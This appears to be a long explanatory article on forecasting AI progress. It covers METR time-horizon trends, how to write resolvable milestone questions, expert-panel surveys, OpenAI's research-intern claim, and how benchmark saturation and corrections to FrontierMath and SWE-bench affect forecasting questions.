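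From that day, unless METR revised the result, the answer could not be below 3.1 hours, and forecasters had to move any probability they had placed below that. The record also cast doubt on the growth rate behind their forecasts. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is one doubling every seven months. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI milestones, put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That rate would give about 5.5 to 6.5 hours by the end of the year. Todd, who also sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, had predicted 6 hours. One strong model can be a lucky jump rather than a new trend, but anyone who had assumed a seven-month doubling time had reason to reconsider in May instead of waiting until December.

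The experts' other median forecast was that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about as many doublings as going from 1.5 to 3.4, so the two medians imply that growth which takes eight months in 2026 will take at least three years afterwards. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but many may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

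A forecast of a record can prove too low at any time, but it cannot prove too high until the window ends. Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025, so he knew a year before the deadline that his forecast was too low. If he had forecast 99%, he could not have known that it was too high until the end of 2026. Anyone who reviews forecasts before their deadlines will therefore tend to find more that were too low than too high.

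The signal can also arrive later than the achievement. Todd writes that AI reached three hours on METR's measure in April, probably going by the model's announcement. The Forecasting Research Institute gives May 8, the day METR updated its chart. A forecaster who relies on the chart must wait for METR to test a model and publish the result.

### How to choose deadlines and indicators

An intermediate indicator is a measure, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, that should change before the milestone is reached. The following procedure produces a set of questions that give information before then.

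1. Start from the decision that the forecast is meant to inform. If a company has to settle its security budget in January 2028, the most important deadline is the end of 2027, even if the milestone will probably come later.
2. Add earlier deadlines where enough probability has built up. Suppose the final deadline has 45%. Passing an earlier deadline that had 1% lowers this only to 44%, whereas passing one that had 25% lowers it to 27%. Gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between deadlines work well. If the hazard rate is rising, the deadlines should be closer together towards the end.
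3. For each possible indicator, write down the milestone's probability if the indicator reaches its threshold and if it doesn't. Suppose these are 60% and 30%, and the indicator has an even chance of reaching the threshold. The average is 45%, which has to match the forecast for the milestone itself. If the two conditional probabilities are nearly equal, the indicator is not worth a question.
4. Set thresholds that could go either way, with dates well before the decision. An easy threshold and a hard one together can give a signal in both directions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this for five kinds of task, including video games, logistics and mathematics. For each kind, the author chose one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and another with about a 20% chance. Failure on the easy task is bad news for AI progress and success on the hard one is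 good news. The author checked all ten in August, more than four months before the deadline.
5. When a deadline passes, do the arithmetic for silence before considering the news. Otherwise it is easy to leave a forecast unchanged and not notice that this takes a reason.

Step 3 is the hardest, because people disagree about what the indicators mean. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reported "significant disagreement" over what tests of AI's research ability imply. METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters to find out where they differed most.

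### When an indicator moves but the milestone doesn't

An indicator can rise quickly while the milestone gets no nearer, and one cause is the scale used to measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who counted doublings would have overestimated how much the first increase meant.

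A benchmark can also leave out what makes the milestone hard. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He attributes this gap to benchmarks favouring tasks with clear answers that a computer can check.

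METR's own results give some support to this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment and her colleagues at METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the measured time horizon kept growing exponentially, but that METR's staff didn't find any of the new evaluations designed by AI models useful. The time horizon may still be a good indicator for a milestone such as "AI writes most of a company's code". For "AI runs a research programme without human help", a forecaster should give it less weight and also look for a measure of judgment.

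The reverse can happen too, when a forecaster lowers the requirement for the milestone. The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizon to predict when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, first thought this would take an 80% time horizon of three years. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he cut that to one year. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement brings the milestone forward by about six months, even if METR's chart doesn't change. The conditional probabilities from step 3 are then out of date, and the forecaster has to write new ones before using the next reading.

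## Writing a milestone question that can be resolved

Many people want to forecast the milestone "AI can do a researcher's job", but nobody could resolve a question worded that way, even if it had a deadline. The wording doesn't specify which researcher, which parts of the job, how much human help is allowed, or who would check.

### A drafting procedure

1. Name an event that an outsider could observe. A useful check is the "clairvoyance test" of the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock: someone who could see the future should be able to say for certain whether the event happened. Metaculus recommends the test to question writers. One of its examples of a question that struggles to pass is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because it is unclear how to define an AI's goal.
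2. Decide whether the event is a single occurrence or a lasting state. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a bet from 2016 that a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat item for under $100 "by the end of 2021". It was unclear whether this meant the period leading up to that date or any period before it. An arbiter had to settle the bet and was still unsure of the answer afterwards.
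3. Choose the format. A single occurrence suits a window or date question, and a lasting state suits a point-in-time question. If a window question is about a state, it needs a minimum duration, such as 30 days in a row.
4. Fix which date counts. A lab can reach a milestone months before anyone outside confirms it, and the deadline may fall in between.
5. Name a source and a fallback. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* distinguishes questions about what a source will publish from questions about the facts. Metaculus assumes the latter unless the author says otherwise, and advises listing fallback sources. Gil gives an example of what can go wrong without one. A contract on a North Korean missile launch named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. The launch took place, the department declined to comment, and the contract resolved No.
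6. Allow time for evidence to arrive. The criteria can set one deadline for the event and another for the evidence: "before January 1, 2028, according to evidence made public by March 31, 2028". Otherwise the resolver has to guess on January 1 whether something happened in late December that nobody has reported yet.
7. Test the edge cases. The writer can invent five or six awkward outcomes and ask two people to resolve each one separately. Any disagreement points to a gap in the criteria. Another check is to read the reasoning behind a few trial forecasts. If the forecasters argue about what the question means and not about what will happen, the criteria are too loose.

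If a flaw in a question turns up after forecasting has begun, changing the criteria can be unfair to people who relied on the old ones. One of Gil's suggestions is to close the question, score it on its original terms and open a corrected version.

### Which date counts

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo runs driverless taxis, so "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these may happen months apart.

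AI milestones have the same problem. Suppose a lab's system first passes a difficult test on November 20, 2027. The lab announces this on December 15 and publishes the details on January 20, 2028, and outside testers confirm the result on March 10. If the window ends on December 31, 2027, the question resolves Yes if the date of achievement or announcement counts, and No if the date of publication or verification counts.

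| Date that counts | What the resolver needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | A credible record of when the system did it | The lab may reveal it much later, or never |
| Announced | A dated public statement | The claim may be false, and the lab chooses when to make it |
| Published | A report with methods and results | Publication takes time, and the lab may not publish |
| Verified | Confirmation by a named outside tester | The tester may lack access, time or money |

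The choice also changes the probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab will reach the milestone within 12 months, at a constant hazard rate, and that verification always takes three months. The lab must then succeed in the first nine months for verification to fall within the window. The probability of that is 1 − 0.7^(9/12), or about 23%. With the rising rate from the earlier tables, it is 18%.

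For most capability milestones, the date of achievement is closest to what people want to know. A question can use that date and still require outside confirmation, as in "achieved before January 1, 2028 and verified by June 30, 2028". The later deadline leaves time to verify a success in December 2027, although the question would still resolve No if testing ran past June 30.

### One event or one reading

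A single qualifying event is enough to resolve a window question Yes. To resolve it No, the resolver has to be satisfied that nothing qualified at any time in the window. A lack of news coverage is good evidence of that only if a qualifying event would have been widely reported.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that confirming that something didn't happen is one of the main difficulties when AI agents resolve questions. One of the paper's questions was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists within an eleven-week window. The agents resolved it wrongly, because a lack of search results didn't mean the Treasury had added no names. An AI system's first week-long research project could also go largely unnoticed, particularly inside a lab.

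Window questions also lead to disputes over borderline claims. Suppose companies make ten borderline claims in a year, and the resolver has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false Yes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A point-in-time question that needs a single judgment carries the 5% risk only once. The criteria for a window question should therefore list what doesn't count, such as a demonstration with hand-picked outputs or a score on a test that the lab wrote itself.

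A point-in-time question needs only one reading of its source, but it fails if the source is unavailable that day, has changed its method (as when a benchmark's owner revises old scores) or shows an old figure. The criteria can cover all three cases by specifying, for example, "the most recent figure published on or before December 31, 2027, if it is no more than 30 days old, and otherwise the first figure published in January 2028, using the method in force when this question opened".

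Someone should also save a copy of the source on the day. Another of Bosse and colleagues' questions depended on what a US government web page had listed during a past period. One AI model resolved it from the current page because the page's update date fell inside the period. Another model, with a suitable prompt, found archived copies from the right dates.

A single reading can also be easy to manipulate. Gil cites a market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The answer was his total at the end of the week minus his total at the start, so he could lower it by deleting old tweets. An AI company could similarly time a release to top a leaderboard on the day the reading is taken.

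### The research milestone in three formats

The questions below all use the same hypothetical test to turn "AI can do a researcher's job" into something a resolver could check. A named independent evaluator collects 50 unpublished machine-learning tasks, each of which took a skilled researcher two to five days. An AI system gets the same written instructions and no further human help. Three reviewers judge the results without knowing who produced them. The system passes if at least two reviewers accept its work on 25 or more tasks.

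| Format | Question | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Window | Will any AI system complete a passing run between January 1 and December 31, 2027, according to results that the evaluator publishes by March 31, 2028? | Whether anyone could still use the system at the end of the year |
| Point-in-time | Will any AI system that the public can pay to use on December 31, 2027 pass the test? (The evaluator tests those versions in January and publishes by March 31.) | Systems that only a lab's staff can use, and any system that passed in June but was no longer on sale |
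| Date | When will an AI system first complete a passing run? (The range runs from January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2035, with an option for "later".) | Whether the ability becomes widely available, and when it first existed if the evaluator tests only twice a year |

Another weakness of the window version is that labs can keep trying. A system that can do 45% of such tasks falls short of the standard, but it still has a 28% chance of passing on any one set of 50. If five systems of that quality take the test, there is an 81% chance that at least one passes. Requiring a system to pass again on 50 new tasks cuts this chance to 34%.

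All three versions leave out part of a researcher's job. Tests that provide written instructions don't measure the ability to choose which problems to study or to decide which results are worth pursuing.

### OpenAI's two dated goals

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals in a post that Kellogg (2025) copied in *Bluesky Thread*. OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (the chips that run AI models), and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman added that the company might "totally fail".

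On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that works "under human direction" and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim did not include the number of GPUs.

Suppose a forecasting site had asked, "Will OpenAI announce before October 1, 2026 that it has an automated research intern?" Anyone could have resolved this as Yes from OpenAI's website. However, Metaculus advises against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, out of concern that people under pressure choose vague language, as when a losing candidate avoids conceding. A company with a public deadline has the opposite incentive, to declare success. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research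 Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

A question about whether OpenAI really had such a system would have been much harder to resolve. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help. OpenAI reported that, in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Such help fits with working "under human direction", but many of those successes wouldn't count under the hypothetical test above, which allows no help. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes.

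OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An outside resolver would need the tasks, the results and a record of each human intervention to judge the claim.

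The date is unclear too. If "by September" meant before September 1, the announcement on September 6 came too late. OpenAI may still have reached the goal in time, since its data on task success ran from January to July. Before the announcement, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. A date question could have used the date of the announcement, but there was no firm date of achievement.

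The 2028 goal is even vaguer. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) quotes Altman saying that the aim was to have a true automated AI researcher "and define what that means". OpenAI's 2026 post describes a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. That description might fit either a modest system or one that replaces most of the research staff.

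A writer could cover this goal with two questions, both with the deadline "before April 1, 2028" so that all of March counts. One would resolve yes if OpenAI announces on its website that it has reached the goal. The other would resolve yes if a named outside evaluator reports that the system has passed a fixed test, which should require the system to choose its own research problems. The writer should set the definition now and state that any later definition from OpenAI won't replace it.

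The second question also needs a rule in case OpenAI refuses access. If a refusal resolves the question as No, the forecast combines the chance that the system is good enough with the chance that OpenAI lets anyone check. If a refusal annuls the question, the forecast covers only systems that OpenAI is willing to have tested, which are likely to be the better ones.

### When a panel decides

If a milestone has no suitable test, experts can vote on whether it has been reached. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members also forecast METR's 80% time horizon. In the same spring 2026 survey, the institute asked for the probability that more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in which year this would happen if it does.

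The definition required a commercially available AI system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

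For someone who gave exactly those answers, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and the chance by 2065 is 60%, so the date with even odds is in the late 2050s. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore be a misquotation, though an easy one to make. A footnote in the institute's summary also gives a different definition, the first year in which a commercial AI system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher standard of performance, has no cost limit, and refers to the year AI reaches the standard rather than the year a panel agrees that it has. A resolver would need to know which definition the panelists had seen.

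A majority of the panel can form in one survey and disappear in the next, so the criteria should specify whether one survey is enough. The panel may also end before the question does. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey whose first wave was in 2025. A question that runs to 2100 needs a way to replace the panelists, or another body to vote in their place.

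#### The dispute over the scenario question

An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute's report initially said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election.

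The two numbers match only if the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, shows how far apart they can be. In an example adapted from titotal, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, which is her best answer under the squared-error scoring that titotal says the institute uses. An expert with the same view of the panel would answer 23% only if she thought rapid progress had about a 4% chance.

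Many respondents probably didn't do this calculation. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that others answered as if it had asked for a probability. Nobody can tell from the published average how many misread it.

The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. Its researchers defended asking about the panel, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question could not be scored. They also considered the panel's collective judgment more trustworthy than any one expert's, and said the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. The difficulty of scoring a direct question is a good reason to include a question about the vote, but not to leave out the direct one. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario, the chance that each will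 be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will recognise a scenario if it happens.

Bouchard's main objection was that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress, such as AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. With no lower option, respondents may have treated this as the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard also cited a survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the median date for AGI by 69 years. The author replied that the two words may not mean the same thing. Without a second version of the LEAP question to compare, we can't tell how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers.

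These problems also arise outside LEAP. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring among the limitations of expert surveys, and a panel that resolves questions is itself an expert survey. It helps to tell the panelists what the question is for. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a proposal for principles of resolution, recommends letting intent guide ambiguous cases, especially when the answer depends on expert opinion.

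### How often questions fail

Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch provide some of the best numbers on how often questions fail. Their AI agents drafted 14,073 questions in autumn 2025, mostly from news articles. Other agents checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. This left 1,499 questions, about one in nine, due to resolve by the end of the year.

The researchers estimate that about 96% of these questions were verifiable and unambiguous, and that their system resolved about 95% correctly. Both estimates are based on 100 questions that an expert forecaster resolved by hand. Three had to be annulled, and the system had resolved four wrongly. To adjust for the small sample, the researchers added one success and one failure, which gives an annulment rate of 4/102 (3.9%) and an error rate of 5/102 (4.9%). The 95% intervals are wide, from 1.1% to 8.4%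 for annulments and from 1.6% to 9.8% for errors.

The study compares its annulment rate favourably with Metaculus' historical rate of about 8%, but 8% is inside the interval for the study's rate, so the two rates may not differ. Outside forecasters also reviewed 149 of the questions and rejected 12 (about 8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

All three questions that needed annulment lacked the data needed to resolve them. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two didn't publish the required figures. The automatic resolver caught only one of the three. It annulled five of the full 1,499 questions, but at a rate of 3.9%, nearly 60 would have needed annulment. Most of the flawed questions therefore probably received a Yes or a No.

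Questions on AI milestones are likely to fail more often than those in the study, which all resolved within about three months. None of the study's 12 topic groups was about AI capabilities. Over several years, companies have more time to rename products, and evaluators have more time to change their methods or close. For a question that runs that long, Metaculus' 8% is probably a better starting point than 4%.

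The expert needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question, even with help from AI, and up to 55 minutes for the hardest. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Checking a year of company claims about automated research would take far longer, which is a good reason to use a source that is already compiled, such as an evaluator's public list of results.

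## Forecasting benchmark scores and saturation

Benchmarks suit forecasting because someone else has already chosen the tasks and publishes the results. But a question about how well AI will do on a benchmark can have any of four targets.

| Target | Example | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a date | What will the top score on the leaderboard be on December 31? | What the leaderboard shows that day |
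| Highest score before a date | What is the highest score anyone will report before January 1? | Every score in the window |
| Date of crossing a threshold | When will a model first score 80%? | The first score that qualifies |
| Date of saturation | When will the benchmark stop separating the best models? | The scores of several models and the size of the test |

As long as a benchmark's problems stay the same, the best score to date cannot fall. The best score on December 31 is therefore also the highest reached by then, and a forecast of it implies a forecast of whether each threshold will be reached by that date.

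Window and point-in-time questions can have different answers when a benchmark's problems change, as they do on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the benchmark's hard problems from the third quarter of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, scores on later problem sets may be lower, but a question about the highest score can no longer resolve below 33%. The median expert had forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

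A question's date can also refer either to when a model existed or to when someone tested it. Manifold, a play-money prediction market site, ran a market called *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, with a date of December 31, 2025. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Ten days before that date, the top score was 18.8%. *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro in December, but Epoch AI did not score it until January, when it got 31%. A rule that counted late tests of 2025 models would have moved the answer from the 10–20% range to 30–40%. In October, traders had given those ranges probabilities of 50% and 5%.

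### When a benchmark is saturated

People use "saturated" for anything from matching human experts to getting nearly every answer right. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are both too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest score achievable in practice. If the scores are this close but well below that maximum, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because better models may still score differently on it. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, since two models can both outscore people and still differ from each other.

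To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They divide the gap by an estimate of the statistical error in it and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

Index = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of test questions. The usual error formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions don't look far more precise than the rest. They treat an index of 0.7 or more as high, which means the gap is at most about 0.6 times its estimated error.

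This index can differ greatly from the everyday meaning of saturation. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4 with a score of 97.6%. The other four scores in its table are 87.8% (twice), 83.0% and 73.2%. With 41 questions, the 24-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1.3 times its estimated error, so the index is only 0.18, which counts as low. Astra has almost no room left to improve, but the benchmark still separates it from Claude Opus 5, which has the lowest score. If the fifth-best model got 39 of the 41 questions right, the index would be 0.95. A question about when Tier 4 saturates could therefore have resolved in September under the everyday meaning and still be open under the index.

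Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which AI companies had used repeatedly in their reports. Of these, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. The share at or above that level was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The rise with age isn't statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a model that combined all the factors.

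Benchmarks with more questions were also less saturated. This is partly because of the formula, in which having more questions makes the same gap look more significant. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to rule out a benefit. Whether models chose from a list of answers or wrote their own did not matter either. Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of similar age.

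29 out of 60 is a useful starting point for a question about a popular benchmark, but some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated. The index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark with five models stuck at 30% would also get a high value. The categories are also sensitive to the settings. Dividing by n instead of √n left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same one of five categories, although their ranking changed little. A question that resolves on the index has to specify the formula, the number of models and the date of the leaderboard.

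### Fitting an S-shaped curve

Scores on a benchmark often rise slowly while the problems are too hard, then quickly, and then slowly again near the ceiling. Forecasters can fit a curve of this shape to the running best. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

S(t) = A + (L − A) / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

A is the starting level, L is the ceiling, k is the speed of the rise, and m is the date of the midpoint. The forecaster lists every record score with its date, finds the four values that bring the curve closest to those points, and reads off the score at the deadline or the date when the curve reaches a threshold.

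In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted three curves to scores on five benchmarks up to December 2025: a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve, which is an S-shape that takes longer to level off. The logistic curve fitted best for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a ceiling of 94%, and for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with a ceiling of 92%. For the coding benchmark HumanEval, the best-fitting curve had an impossible ceiling of 104%. A straight line fitted best for two mathematics benchmarks, but that trend cannot continue past 100%.

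Each fit used only seven to ten record scores to estimate as many as four unknowns, so these ceilings are rough guesses. The ceiling for GPQA Diamond has already proved wrong, since all six models in OpenAI's September table scored above 92% on it and Astra scored 96.0%.

The ceiling matters so much because early scores reveal little about it. On the original FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score was 6.25% in July 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38% in March 2026. A forecaster in March who set A to zero could draw a logistic curve exactly through these two points with a ceiling of either 100% or 70%. The first curve reaches 91% at the end of 2026, and the second reaches 67%.

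A 70% ceiling had some support. In October 2025, Epoch AI had published *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Models had by then solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. But that ceiling was an estimate of what models at the time could reach with many attempts, and later models may reach more. Mistakes in the benchmark can also lower the ceiling. A forecaster should try several ceilings, weight them by plausibility, and find out how many of the problems are faulty.

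### A market on the hardest FrontierMath problems

Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* asks for the highest score reported as of December 31, 2026. It copies a question from a survey by the AI Futures Project and AI Digest that closed on January 25, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Traders buy shares in ranges of scores. On May 9, they gave a 12% chance to the range from 80% to 90% and a 4% chance to 90% or more, which add up to a 16% chance of crossing 80% by the end of the year. The same addition gives the chance of crossing any other boundary between ranges, and it also works for a copy of the market from February.

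| Threshold on Tier 4 | Chance of crossing by end of 2026, on February 23 | On May 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 88% |
| 60% | 61% | 73% |
| 70% | 35% | 43% |
| 80% | 13% | 16% |
| 90% | 4% | 4% |

The median in May was about 68%, close to the curve with a ceiling of 70%. GPT-5.4 Pro's record in March had made the middle thresholds look more likely but hardly changed the top of the range.

Two days after the May prices, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on June 12. On June 14, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4. Within five weeks, the record had passed the threshold that traders had given a 16% chance of being reached by December. In September, Astra raised the record to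 97.6%, passing 90% as well.

#### What one outcome can show

A well-calibrated forecaster should see about one in 25 of her 4% events happen, so this outcome doesn't prove that the price was wrong. It does count in favour of people who gave more than 4%, and by an amount one can calculate. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that traders badly underrate AI, so that events they price at 4% really happen 40% of the time. Otherwise, she thinks, their prices are right. After seeing the record pass 90%, she should raise that 10% to

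(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 53%

That is a large change from a single market, but it still leaves the odds close to even. She should update less if she picked this market because its outcome was surprising, since anyone who searches hundreds of markets will find some large misses.

Earlier forecasts from a similar crowd underestimated AI on some benchmarks but not on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people in AI Digest's previous survey with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests computer use. It was seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. On a fifth benchmark, of machine-learning research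 tasks, the median was again close, although some individual forecasts were above the highest possible score.

The Tier 4 outcome also doesn't show whether traders misjudged AI or the benchmark. Traders in May had to guess both whether Epoch AI would correct the problems and how well models would do on them. A trader who gave a correction a 10% chance, a score of 90% on corrected problems a 40% chance, and a score of 90% on the original problems no chance would also have arrived at 4%. She would have been far too doubtful about a correction but much less wrong about AI.

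### How different rules handled the correction

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If models could get no credit on those 19, the highest possible score on the original set was 62%. The true limit may have been higher, because a model can sometimes reach the expected answer despite a flaw. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* repeats Epoch AI's finding that the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. A trend line from 38% in March to 88% in June would therefore combine AI progress with the effect of correcting the test.

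The Manifold market on the best Tier 4 score counts an updated version of the benchmark if Epoch AI releases one of comparable difficulty. This keeps the question useful, but the forecaster Eli Lifland has the final decision on whether the difficulty is comparable. The 97.6% therefore points strongly to the top range but doesn't settle the market by itself.

Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* takes the opposite approach and counts only the original benchmark. When a user suggested allowing for "small tweaks/corrections", the market's creator replied only that the original counts. A later note on a Manifold market with nearly the same text and a threshold of 80% limits the benchmark to Tiers 1–3, the 300 easier problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 of those problems and removed five, which goes beyond the small tweaks the user suggested.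 If the corrected set doesn't count, a Yes may require a score of more than 85% on a test in which over 40% of the problems had errors. Traders had discussed error rates of 5% and 10%. On April 19, the price was 35%.

A market can also resolve on the scores the benchmark's owner publishes. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* uses the top score on Epoch AI's leaderboard. On June 16, four days after the correction, it put the chance of a score of at least 80% at 98.9% for Tier 4 and 99% for Tiers 1–3. Traders needed to know the new scores but didn't have to guess how a judge would treat them.

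Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* covers four benchmarks, with a deadline of September 2026. By August 17, Metaculus had annulled the Tier 4 part, while the other three parts still had forecasts. Metaculus gives no reason on the page, but the likely one is the June correction, which replaced the problems partway through the window.

For a question about AI's abilities, accepting the corrected set is usually the best rule, because faulty problems measure nothing of interest. Keeping the original set protects forecasters who had studied it, but works only if someone continues to run it. Annulling the question is fair to everyone but discards the forecasts.

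Forecasting questions also need a rule for smaller changes to a benchmark. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (units of text) to work on each problem in November 2025. In January 2026, it fixed two Tier 4 problems and adjusted past scores. Each of the 48 private problems was worth about two percentage points, enough to move a model's score across the boundary of a range.

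### Faulty tests, different setups and limits of measurement

A benchmark can lose its value even if nothing replaces it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and stopped treating it as a good measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems) had tests that reject correct solutions. If models could pass none of those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

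The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, seven points below the median forecast. Before the audit, Epoch AI reviewed the 2025 forecasts and doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. The audit makes it more plausible that faulty problems did hold scores down. But models had collectively solved 87% of the problems at least once, more than the supposed ceiling, so some must have passed faulty tests. They may have done so because they had seen the solutions in training, which the audit also found for some problems. A forecaster who extrapolated the scores would have been predicting a mixture of coding skill, memorization and errors in the tests.

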